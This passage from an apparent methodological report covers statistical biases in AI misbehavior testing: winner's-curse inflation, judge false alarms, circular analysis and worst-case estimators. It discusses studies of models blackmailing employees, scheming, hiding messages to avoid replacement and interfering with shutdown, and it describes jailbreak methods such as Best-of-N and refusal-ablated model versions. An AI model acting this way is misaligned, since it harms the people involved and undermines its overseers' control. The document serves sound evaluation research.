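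The two parts act in opposite directions, so the reported maximum can be above or below the worst-case rate. Suppose the team in world B has time to test only 100 of the 200 configurations and picks them at random. Half the time, the sample includes the 30% configuration and the team reports about 30%. The other half, all 100 configurations have a true rate of 2%, and the team reports 8.3% on average, which is about four times their true rate but less than a third of the worst-case rate.

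| Search | Average reported maximum | Selection artifact | Search shortfall | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, all 200 configurations | 9.1% | +7.1 points | 0 | +7.1 points |
| World B, all 200 configurations | 30.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World B, 100 at random | 19.2% | +3.2 points | −14.0 points | −10.8 points |

Selection makes a reported maximum exaggerate the misbehavior rate of the configuration that the search found. If the search was narrow, the model's worst case may still be much worse than the number reported.

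The two errors are easy to confuse, and Smith and Winkler's correction may be an example. For three options one standard error apart, their original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, and the corrected figure is 0.54. They attributed the original figures to a simulation error, but 0.22 is the correct value of a different quantity, the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The other 0.32 is the average value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option.

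### No estimator is unbiased in every case

Van Hasselt explains that, in most cases of interest, no formula can estimate the highest true rate from the measured rates and be correct on average whatever the true rates are. Blumenthal and Cohen proved this in 1968 for two normal distributions, and later work extended the result to any number of candidates and to many other distributions.

Suppose a team runs two configurations with true misbehavior rates p₁ and p₂ a fixed number of times each. No estimator of the higher rate can be right on average for all values of p₁ and p₂. The probability of any particular set of results is a polynomial in p₁ and p₂, so the average value of any estimator is one too. But if p₂ stays at 5% while p₁ rises from 0% to 10%, the higher rate stays at 5% until p₁ reaches 5% and then rises with p₁. Polynomials have no such kinks, so an estimator's average can't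 equal the higher rate everywhere.

The obvious remedy is to split the data, using some runs to choose a configuration and the rest to measure its rate. Because the second set of runs played no part in the choice, it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen configuration's rate. But Van Hasselt proves that this estimate is, on average, below the highest true rate whenever there is any chance of choosing a configuration that doesn't have that rate. Splitting therefore removes the selection artifact but not the search shortfall, and it may increase the shortfall because the choice is based on fewer runs. In world A, every configuration has the same true rate, so the shortfall is zero and a split estimate is correct on average.

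Van Hasselt's simulations show that either method can be worse. In one simulation, 1,000 online advertisements all have a true click rate of 50%, and each is shown to 100 visitors. The highest measured click rate overstates the true rate by more than 15 percentage points, while split estimates have no bias.

In another of Van Hasselt's simulations, 30 advertisements have click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%, with 10,000 visitors each. Here the highest measured rate is the most accurate of the estimates he compared. Even the least biased split method, which chooses an advertisement using all the data but one observation and repeats this for every observation, has a larger average error. Van Hasselt adds that an estimate that errs downward can still help someone show that a value is above some baseline. The right method for a red line therefore depends on what the tester wants to show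 and on how far apart the true rates are, which nobody knows beforehand.

### Measurements of the effect in language-model testing

Several groups measured the winner's curse in language-model evaluation in 2026. They all studied accuracy on tasks with correct answers, where the winner is the best performer rather than the one that misbehaves most often.

The largest effects are in Hu and Tang's experiments with models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of questions that stays the same across rounds, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang planned the main study in advance, with two Qwen2.5 models, three tasks and eight repetitions of each setup, and tested the final instruction on 600 separate questions. When the model used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final instruction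 scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the separate ones. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points.

With so few questions, the loop can report steady progress while nothing improves. Hu and Tang tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good and letting the loop select on 16 questions. The loop reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. When they started GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, from its own best result, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

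These loops resemble automated red-teaming, in which a program keeps modifying whichever prompt has produced the most misbehavior so far. If the program tests each prompt with only a few runs, the rate it reports may be mostly noise. Unlike the loops, which reused one set of questions, a red-teaming program can easily generate new runs for every prompt it tries.

Zhang and colleagues report smaller gaps. They used two search methods to tune prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The best prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and method. After a random search on the mathematics questions, comparing the best prompt's score with the default prompt's correctly showed which prompt was better in only 21 of 44 cases.

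The winner's curse accounts for only part of that gap. The reference value is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts, so the best prompt may exceed it partly because it is better. Zhang and colleagues also chose the prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, averaging over ten such splits. This reduced the excess by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the winner's curse is probably no larger than that.

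Leaderboards rank many models on one benchmark, so their top scores are inflated in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 14 leaderboards and estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The largest overstatements were on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks, and the smallest was on one with 988. To check that the effect was real, they repeatedly ranked the models on a random half of the tasks and rescored the winner on the other half, where it scored 2.38 points lower on average. Using half the tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark.

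One of the 14 is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries in Xu and colleagues' snapshot. The two leaders each scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. That estimated error is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025.

This leaderboard is close to world A in number of candidates and standard error. It has 173 candidates, while world A has 200, and the standard error of a 79% score on 500 tasks is 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 in world A. Yet the overstatement is 0.9 points on the leaderboard and 7.1 in world A. The leaderboard's entries differ in ability and all attempt the same tasks, both of which reduce the bias, while the configurations in world A have identical true rates and independent, skewed errors. A team searching for misbehavior could be in either position. An error of 0.9 points makes little difference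 to a score of 79%, but added to a true rate of 4.5%, it would put a compliant model over a 5% limit.

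## Selection effects that a fresh retest does not remove

The team that reported 16% can rule out sampling luck with a fresh retest, which uses new runs of the configuration that were not used to select it. But a retest still relies on a judge to decide which runs count as misbehavior, and it measures how often the model misbehaves, not why. A search can mislead the team about whether a run is misbehavior and about what caused it, and more runs do not correct either error.

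### Errors by the judge

Suppose, with invented figures, that all 200 configurations have a true misbehavior rate of 2%. The judge catches every bad run but also flags some good ones. Under 190 configurations, it wrongly flags 1% of good runs. Under the other ten, the model has to summarize emails about people hiding messages, and the judge often confuses describing the behavior with doing it, so it wrongly flags 15% of good runs. If f(c) is the share of good runs that the judge wrongly flags under configuration c, then:

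flagged rate = p(c) + (1 − p(c)) × f(c)

The expected measured rate is 3.0% for the 190 configurations and 16.7% for the ten. With 50 runs per configuration, the highest measured rate almost always belongs to one of the ten and averages about 25%. A fresh retest of that configuration with 1,000 runs removes the inflation due to chance and lowers the figure to about 16.7%. But the true rate is still 2%, far below the retest's 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 19%.

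A team that picked a configuration at random would have a 5% chance of picking one of the ten. The search makes selecting one of them almost certain, so a flaw that hardly affects the judge's average accuracy can determine the reported result. If the judge made the same mistakes on every configuration, its errors would not affect which one the search selects, but they would still inflate the retest result.

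The judge can also make the opposite mistake and miss most of the misbehavior under the worst configuration. That configuration then looks safe, so the search does not select it. This adds to the search shortfall, and retesting the configuration that was selected cannot reveal the increase.

Research on jailbreaks shows that searches collect false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, taken from attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each harmful request. At that volume, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest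 after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. If the second judge wrongly flags only 1% of good runs under the ten configurations, independently of the first, counting only the runs that both flag lowers the rate from 16.7% to about 2.1%. But judges often share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, on some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

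Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. Garak, a widely used program that tests language models for vulnerabilities, mostly uses simple rules, such as keyword matching, to decide whether an attack worked. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared its verdicts with those of a language model judging the same outputs. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of 25 attack categories, and the disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. This unevenness is a problem for a search because it will drift towards the categories where its own judge flags too much. Replacing the default judge in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, measured against the verdicts of a separate model.

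The most direct remedy is to read transcripts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common judges on more than five million outputs and found that measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for any new attack or defense. In the invented example, someone who read 100 flagged runs from the retest would find about 12 real cases. Multiplying that 12% by the 16.7% of runs that were flagged gives the true rate of 2%. The transcripts must come from the configuration that the search found, because a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on that configuration. They should include some runs that the judge did not flag, since reading only flagged runs cannot reveal misses.

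### Why removing almost anything lowers the rate

Suppose that the judge is perfect and the team can do unlimited runs. To test whether its model hides messages to protect itself, the team writes a scenario in which the company plans to replace the model. It sees no misbehavior, so it keeps rewording the scenario until the model hides a message in 40% of runs. The team then deletes the threat of replacement, the rate falls to 1%, and the team concludes that the model was trying to preserve itself.

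This is circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose a comparison and to draw conclusions from it. In its example, neuroscientists find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons. They then split the neurons by their activity before treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because some neurons were quiet or active only by chance when the researchers sorted them.

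The team's comparison can go wrong in the same way even without measurement noise, because the model's true rate varies by chance with the wording. Suppose any version of the scenario, with or without the threat, has a 10% chance of a true rate of 40% and a 90% chance of a true rate of 1%. The average is 4.9% either way, so the threat makes no difference overall. The team searches the threatening versions until it finds one at 40%, then deletes the threat, which amounts to drawing a new version at random. The rate then drops to 1% nine times out of ten.

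If the team had searched without the threat and then added it, the rate would have fallen just as far, and the threat would have seemed to improve the model's behavior.

In practice, a scenario usually keeps some of its effect after a change. If r is the correlation between the rates of a scenario before and after the change, and the change has no effect on average, we would expect roughly:

rate after the change = average rate + r × (found rate − average rate)

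With r = 0.5, the expected rate in the example falls from 40% to about 22%. It stays at 40% only if r = 1. If the team has found the worst configuration in the reachable set, any change within the set that affects the rate must lower it.

A simple control is to make changes that should not matter, such as renaming the company. If that also takes the rate from 40% to 1%, the fall after deleting the threat is not evidence of self-preservation. Rewording alone had a huge effect in the insider trading tests, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that minor changes, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, had practically no effect in their environments. Where such changes have so little effect, a large fall after removing a threat is stronger evidence that the threat mattered.

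### A study designed to limit circularity

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior at first, so they modified their environments until some appeared. In some environments a couple of modifications were enough, while in others they tried around a dozen or rewrote large portions. They recognized that modifying environments until the model misbehaved could make their later comparisons circular.

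Their main safeguard was to try each modification on randomly drawn combinations of their twelve factors and randomly chosen models, and to aim for changes that raised the average misbehavior rate. They did this to avoid tuning each environment to the one setup they thought most likely to cause misbehavior. They also registered their research questions and analysis in advance.

In the invented example, the team could test each wording equally often with and without the threat, and keep it if the two rates average at least 20%. A wording with a rate of 40% in one version and 1% in the other averages 20.5%, so the team keeps it whichever version has the high rate. Among the wordings it keeps, the threat makes no difference on average, which is correct in this example.

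Suppose instead that 75% of the test runs include the threat. A wording that works only with the threat now averages 30.25%, while one that works only without it averages 10.75% and fails the cutoff. The team therefore keeps only wordings with a high rate under the threat, and the false effect returns. Järviniemi and colleagues also used uneven proportions to see more misbehavior. Their runs included a goal conflict 75% of the time, some kind of threat to an AI 75% of the time, and a stated goal 89% of the time. They acknowledge that this makes circularity more likely but do not consider it a major limitation.

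The judge flagged 132,669 of the 628,653 runs, or 21%. That figure is not a misbehavior rate for any model, because some combinations of model and environment were deliberately sampled more than others. Even after all the modifications, GPT-5 had no flagged runs in 10 of the 11 environments.

They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of misbehavior. They called six factors strategic because these affect whether misbehaving would serve a goal:

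- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether an AI is under threat
- whether people will review the model's actions
- whether the misbehavior would achieve anything
- whether the model's reasoning is private

The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant content, and instructions to act independently or avoid misalignment. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the explanatory power, and for between 30% and 70% of it in most models. This share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

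Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a significant effect, it increased misbehavior in 92% of cases. Threats, the factor closest to self-preservation, had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehavior would achieve anything had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the consequences do not strongly drive the models' misbehavior, but add that the models may have missed the cues, which were often subtle.

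More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this came from one environment, in which a user tells the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues regard four of their environments as ambiguous in this way. Without those four, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. A retest would not expose this, because a judge that follows the definition will flag the same harmless behavior every time.

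The environments also remain unrealistic despite the safeguards. They are still optimized to produce misbehavior, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, identified them as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their work provides no direct evidence on deeper questions such as whether models scheme, because they had no explicit account of what the models believed or were trying to achieve.

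### The dispute over the blackmail scenarios

Their safeguards are partly a response to criticism from within their own institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those experiments seemed successful until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research similarly relies on anecdotes and often lacks proper control conditions.

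One of Summerfield and colleagues' main examples is *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2025), published by Anthropic. In its best-known scenario, a model working as a company's assistant learns from an email that an employee is having an affair, and uses this to blackmail the employee. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that models can produce such behavior, but say the result is weak evidence of how often it would occur in a less contrived situation.

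One proposed control for experiments that give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut down, is to test the model on a conflict that doesn't involve shutdown. For example, a tester could tell the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over a shutdown is not evidence of self-preservation.

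One defense of the blackmail study is that it shows what can happen, for which one clear example is enough. Järviniemi and colleagues agree that it is acceptable to optimize a scenario to demonstrate that safeguards can fail. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this defense and argue that testers must still show that the behavior repeats. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. Fresh runs of the same scenario can establish whether the behavior repeats, but not what causes it.

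To study what causes misbehavior, Lynch and colleagues also compared versions of their scenarios with and without a goal conflict and a threat to the model. They report changing the scenarios to elicit misbehavior, so some of the difference could result from those changes. Järviniemi and colleagues adapted Lynch's email setting for three of their 11 environments and, with their safeguards in place, also found that conflicts and threats increase misbehavior. This gives the causal claim some independent support, although the behavior they studied was often much milder than blackmail.

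Circularity can also affect much larger studies. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) had language models write scenarios containing a routine task, a conflicting long-term goal and a hint encouraging the model to pursue that goal. They kept a scenario only if a judge found scheming by at least one of four models, which left 400. They then removed the hint from every scenario and, in some tests, the goal too. Models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs with the goal alone and in 22% to 32% with neither goal nor hint. Ruan and colleagues therefore called explicit goals the strongest driver of scheming.

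Some of that fall was to be expected, because every scenario had passed the screening with the goal and hint present. The screening probably doesn't explain all of it, since one flagged run among four models was enough to pass. The judge may also have contributed, because it counts pursuing a long-term goal beyond the user's task as a sign of misalignment, so a model that follows the goal in its instructions already meets one of the two conditions for scheming. When Ruan and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, it caught every real case, and its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that were real cases) were both 83.03%. These results are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the check does not show that it can recognize an innocent run.

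In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues began with realistic settings and found almost no scheming. The highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Adding prompt text designed to encourage goal-directed behavior could produce high rates of scheming, but text taken from real AI products rarely did.

### Limits on behavior and limits on motives

Circular analysis does not affect a red line that only limits how often a behavior occurs. For example, the 5% limit on hiding messages that recommend discontinuing the assistant applies regardless of why the model hides them. If a fresh retest with a carefully checked judge finds a rate of 16%, the model is over the limit under that configuration, even if the team rewrote the scenario a hundred times to get there. The developer can still argue that the configuration is outside the reachable set.

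If the red line instead said that a model must not act to preserve itself in more than 5% of runs, hidden messages would count only if self-preservation explained them. The obvious evidence would be a comparison of runs with and without a threat. Wording such as "deliberately" or "in order to" also makes compliance depend on the cause of the behavior.

A low rate can be just as hard to interpret. In an example from Järviniemi and colleagues, one model interferes with shutdown procedures much less often than others. It may be less inclined to preserve itself, or it may have learned not to interfere with procedures that people set up. In the second case, it could pass every shutdown test and still protect itself against other kinds of threats.

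To test whether a threat of replacement motivates misbehavior, a team should choose its scenarios without favoring those where the threat produces the most misbehavior, then add the threat to a random half of the runs. If the misbehavior rate is higher in that half, the threat has an effect. The model might still be acting out a familiar story about a threatened AI, so the team would also need to vary whether the misbehavior could prevent the replacement.

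## Estimating the worst-case rate from a search

After a team has defined misbehavior and checked its judge, it still has to turn a search over many configurations into an estimate of the worst-case rate. The team that reported 16% needs an accurate rate for the configurations it tested and some idea of how much worse the untested ones might be. Standard statistical methods handle the tested configurations fairly well, but to estimate rates for the untested ones, the team has to assume something about how they resemble those it tested.

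### Retesting and sample splitting

The simplest correction is to retest. If the team runs the found configuration another 1,000 times and the judge counts 90 bad runs, the new estimate is 9%, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 11%. This interval is valid because the team chose the configuration before the new runs began. The estimate should leave out the original 50 runs, since pooling them would give 98 bad runs in 1,050, or 9.3%, and bring back a little of the inflation.

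The retest gives an unbiased estimate of the found configuration's rate, but it underestimates the worst-case rate on average because of the search shortfall. The found configuration belongs to the reachable set, so if its true rate is at least 7%, the lower end of the retest's interval, the worst-case rate is also at least 7%. The upper end, 11%, is a limit only on the found configuration's rate.

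The team can reduce the shortfall by retesting its top ten configurations, because 50 runs may have ranked them in the wrong order. Picking the highest of the ten retests introduces selection bias again, but much less of it. If all ten had a true rate of 5% and the team ran each 1,000 times, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points and the highest retest would overstate its true rate by about 1 point. Retesting that configuration again would remove this bias.

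Sometimes new runs are impossible, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model and only the logs remain. The team can then use half of its runs to choose a configuration and half to measure it, though this makes the choice less reliable. In world B, a team that uses the full 50 runs to choose almost always finds the one configuration at 30%. With 25 runs it does so about 96% of the time, and the average split estimate falls to about 29%.

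Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the same data. The team chooses a configuration on the first half and measures its rate on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two rates. But if the two halves pick different configurations, the average is not the rate of either one.

The team can also estimate the bias and subtract it. In a bootstrap correction, the team repeatedly draws artificial datasets from its own data, records how much the winner's rate in each one exceeds that option's rate in the original data, and lowers the reported rate by the average excess. The ordinary bootstrap becomes unreliable when two options are exactly tied for the highest true rate.

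In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no correction was best in every case. To estimate the selected option's true value, they recommend cross-fitting when the options are equal or moderately different, and the uncorrected figure when the differences are large. To estimate the value of the truly best option, they recommend the bootstrap correction when the differences are moderate. They also warn that removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable, so a corrected figure can be right on average and still too imprecise to use.

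### Intervals that allow for the search

A team can also keep all its data and widen its confidence intervals. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, every one contains its configuration's true rate. That confidence level holds whichever configuration the team singles out afterwards.

The easiest way to construct confidence limits that hold for all configurations at once is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of configurations. With 200 configurations and a total error of 5%, each limit can have at most a 0.025% chance of being wrong. In world B, 15 bad runs in 50 would normally give a lower limit of about 19.5%. Correcting for 200 configurations reduces that limit to about 11%.

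The team's own result is less conclusive. For 8 bad runs in 50, the corrected lower limit is 3.4%, so the data are compatible with a true rate on either side of 5%. The ordinary lower limit is 8.2%, which would suggest that the configuration's rate is clearly above 5%.

The correction grows slowly with the size of the search. If world B had 2,000 configurations, the lower limit for 15 bad runs in 50 would still be about 9%. The method works regardless of how the measurements are correlated. The search can also be adaptive, meaning the team uses earlier results to decide what to test next, as long as the team fixes the maximum number of configurations and the number of runs for each in advance, and gives each configuration its own new runs.

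The correction loosens upper limits more. With 200 configurations and 50 runs each, a configuration with no bad runs has a corrected upper limit of 15%. The intervals must also be wide enough to cover configurations that had no chance of producing the highest rate, so they are wider than necessary when one configuration has a much higher rate than the rest.

Conditional intervals avoid that waste. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed them for this problem in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Computing one means taking it as given that the found configuration won, and comparing its measured rate only with results that would also have won.

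Suppose the found configuration has a measured rate of 16% with a standard error of 1 point and normally distributed errors. An ordinary 95% lower limit is 14.4%, and a simultaneous limit for 200 configurations is 12.5%. The conditional limit depends on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's measured rate | Conditional lower limit |
|---|---|
| 13% | 14.3% |
| 15% | 12.8% |
| 15.5% | 9.9% |
| 15.8% | 1.0% |

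The correction barely widens the interval when the runner-up is three standard errors behind, but makes it so wide that it is nearly useless when the runner-up is very close. A configuration with a true rate of 1% would practically never reach a measured rate above 15.8%, but if it did, it would most likely land only just above. Given that the configuration won, a measured rate of 16% is therefore not surprising enough to rule out a true rate of 1%.

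Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also proposed a hybrid that prevents this. The tester first calculates a simultaneous interval using a small part of the allowed error, then calculates a conditional interval restricted to values inside the first. If the first step uses a tenth of the 5% error, the lower limit in the example can't fall below about 11.9%, however close the runner-up is. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary in their simulations.

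Both methods assume roughly normal errors, which is a poor approximation for a rate based on a few bad runs in 50. They also need an exact description of how the search selected its winner. That description is simple if the winner is the highest of 200 measured rates, but it would be very complicated for a program that rewrote its prompts over hundreds of rounds. When misbehavior is rare or the search is adaptive, a red-line tester is usually better off with a fresh retest or with exact simultaneous limits.

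### SIREN

SIREN is a method for reporting results after a search over prompts. Zhang and colleagues designed it for benchmark scores, where the aim is to find the prompt that performs best. It begins when the search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search kept.
2. Take a separate set of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and convert the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
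4. Measure every prompt's accuracy on the second half, and average these accuracies using the weights.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions many times.

The last step accounts for how each question can affect the result through both the measured accuracies and the weights. It does not require rerunning the search.

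SIREN uses weights instead of taking the best prompt because near-ties make ordinary intervals too narrow. Zhang and colleagues simulated two prompts with 17 different gaps in quality. When the method picked a single winner in each split, its 95% intervals contained the right value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case. Coverage was lowest for small but real gaps, where the winner often changed from split to split and the change mattered. With weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

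Another simulation shows that comparing uncorrected best scores can make one of two equally accurate systems look better. Both systems had a true accuracy of about 60%, and each was tested on 500 questions. The first system always had three candidate prompts. When the second also had three, its best score overstated its accuracy by 1.5 points. When the second had 50, its best score overstated its accuracy by 4.0 points, and it came out ahead in 94% of simulations. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.3 points of the truth on average.

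In the MMLU-Pro experiments, SIREN correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 42 of the 44 random-search cases on mathematics, twice as many as the best prompt's score did. This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value came from SIREN's own weighting rule. The advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new questions. The average error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 points for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases.

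For a red line, the main problem is which quantity SIREN estimates. In the MMLU-Pro experiments, it weights each prompt in proportion to e^(s/τ), where s is the prompt's score as a fraction and τ is a temperature set to 1. At that temperature, scores between 0 and 1 produce similar weights. Suppose a shortlist contains one configuration with a misbehavior rate of 30% and nine with 2%. Ignoring noise, SIREN with τ = 1 would give about 5.6%, close to the plain average of 4.8%. With τ = 0.1 it would give about 20%, and it would approach 30% only with a much smaller τ. But a small τ makes the weighting behave almost like picking a single winner, which caused the unreliable intervals.

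SIREN's guarantees also apply only to a frozen shortlist and a stated reporting rule. They do not cover what another run of the search might have found, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work. SIREN therefore does not estimate a worst-case rate, and it could estimate a search-procedure rate only if the search were rerun. A red-line tester can still borrow its method of selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another, repeated over many splits so that the result does not depend on one lucky split.

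### Forecasting the worst of many untested configurations

However much data we have on 200 tested configurations, we cannot bound the misbehavior rate of an untested one without an assumption about how they are related. Jones and colleagues assume that tested and future queries come from the same distribution, and use this to forecast how the highest misbehavior rate grows as the number of queries increases.

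Jones and colleagues first measured each query's elicitation probability, which is its misbehavior rate p(c). A query that produces no bad output in one run may still have a probability of 0.1% or 1%, and these small values show how quickly the rates rise toward the worst queries. For most of their experiments on dangerous substances, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's output probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same information.

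They convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of distributions. If one of these, the Gumbel family, applies to the scores, then far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate Q(n), the threshold that only 1 in n queries reaches. They use Q(n) as their forecast of the highest probability among n queries.

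In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by a constant factor. Suppose we test 1,000 configurations and estimate that Q(100) is 1% and Q(1,000) is 3%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 4.61 to 3.51, a factor of 0.76. Applying this factor once more gives a forecast of about 7% for 10,000 configurations, and applying it twice gives about 13% for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous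 error because a developer may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors averaged less than 2 percentage points.

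The forecasts were better when Jones and colleagues measured what a red line would refer to. They sampled 100 to 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and counted those containing a key piece of dangerous information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest rate in the test would stay the highest. When the true maximum rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

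They used multiple-choice questions about power and shutdown to forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose the misaligned answer under the worst system prompt. The average error on single questions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average errors rose to 14 and 18 points. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods performed about equally well. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

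The line depends on only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. With 100 queries, the ten highest are the top 10%, which may not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them against billions of queries would have cost too much.

The method estimates the highest rate among a stated number of configurations drawn from use, and any report of the result needs to include that number. It cannot estimate the worst-case rate itself, because −ln Q(n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the forecast always approaches 100%. In the example, the forecast passes 50% at about a billion configurations. It would keep rising even if the true rates stopped at 16%.

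### Measuring very low rates

Repeated sampling requires many runs when bad outputs are rare. If a query has a harmful output in 1 of every 10,000 runs, 500 runs will contain none about 95% of the time. Jones and colleagues therefore relied on the probability of one fixed answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

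They first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the model was sampled 10,000 times on each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To estimate such rates more cheaply, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations, for example by partly removing the pattern associated with refusals. They sample answers from this version, where harmful ones are common, and then correct for the difference:

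estimated rate = average of [harmful? × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)]

Here "harmful?" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model than under the unsafe version. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 0.01%.

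If the unsafe version mostly writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, a few answers with large weights will dominate the average and make it unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' predictions, or switch to the original after the first part of the answer, and use a sample of queries to choose the settings automatically. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often a model flatters the user or makes up facts when answering harmless questions.

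They used these estimates to study the effect of rewording requests. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to break the safeguards. Paraphrasing could change the harmful rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase.

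The worst of 25 estimates could be inflated because it was selected for being the highest. Angell and colleagues checked for this by retesting with ordinary sampling. On 100 of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. Most of the effect of rewording is therefore real.

Finally, they predicted the worst case among unseen queries without fitting a line. If F is the share of tested queries with a rate no higher than some threshold, then:

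chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 0.5% of tested configurations have misbehavior rates above 20%, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 new configurations will too. With 1,000 new configurations, the chance is over 99%.

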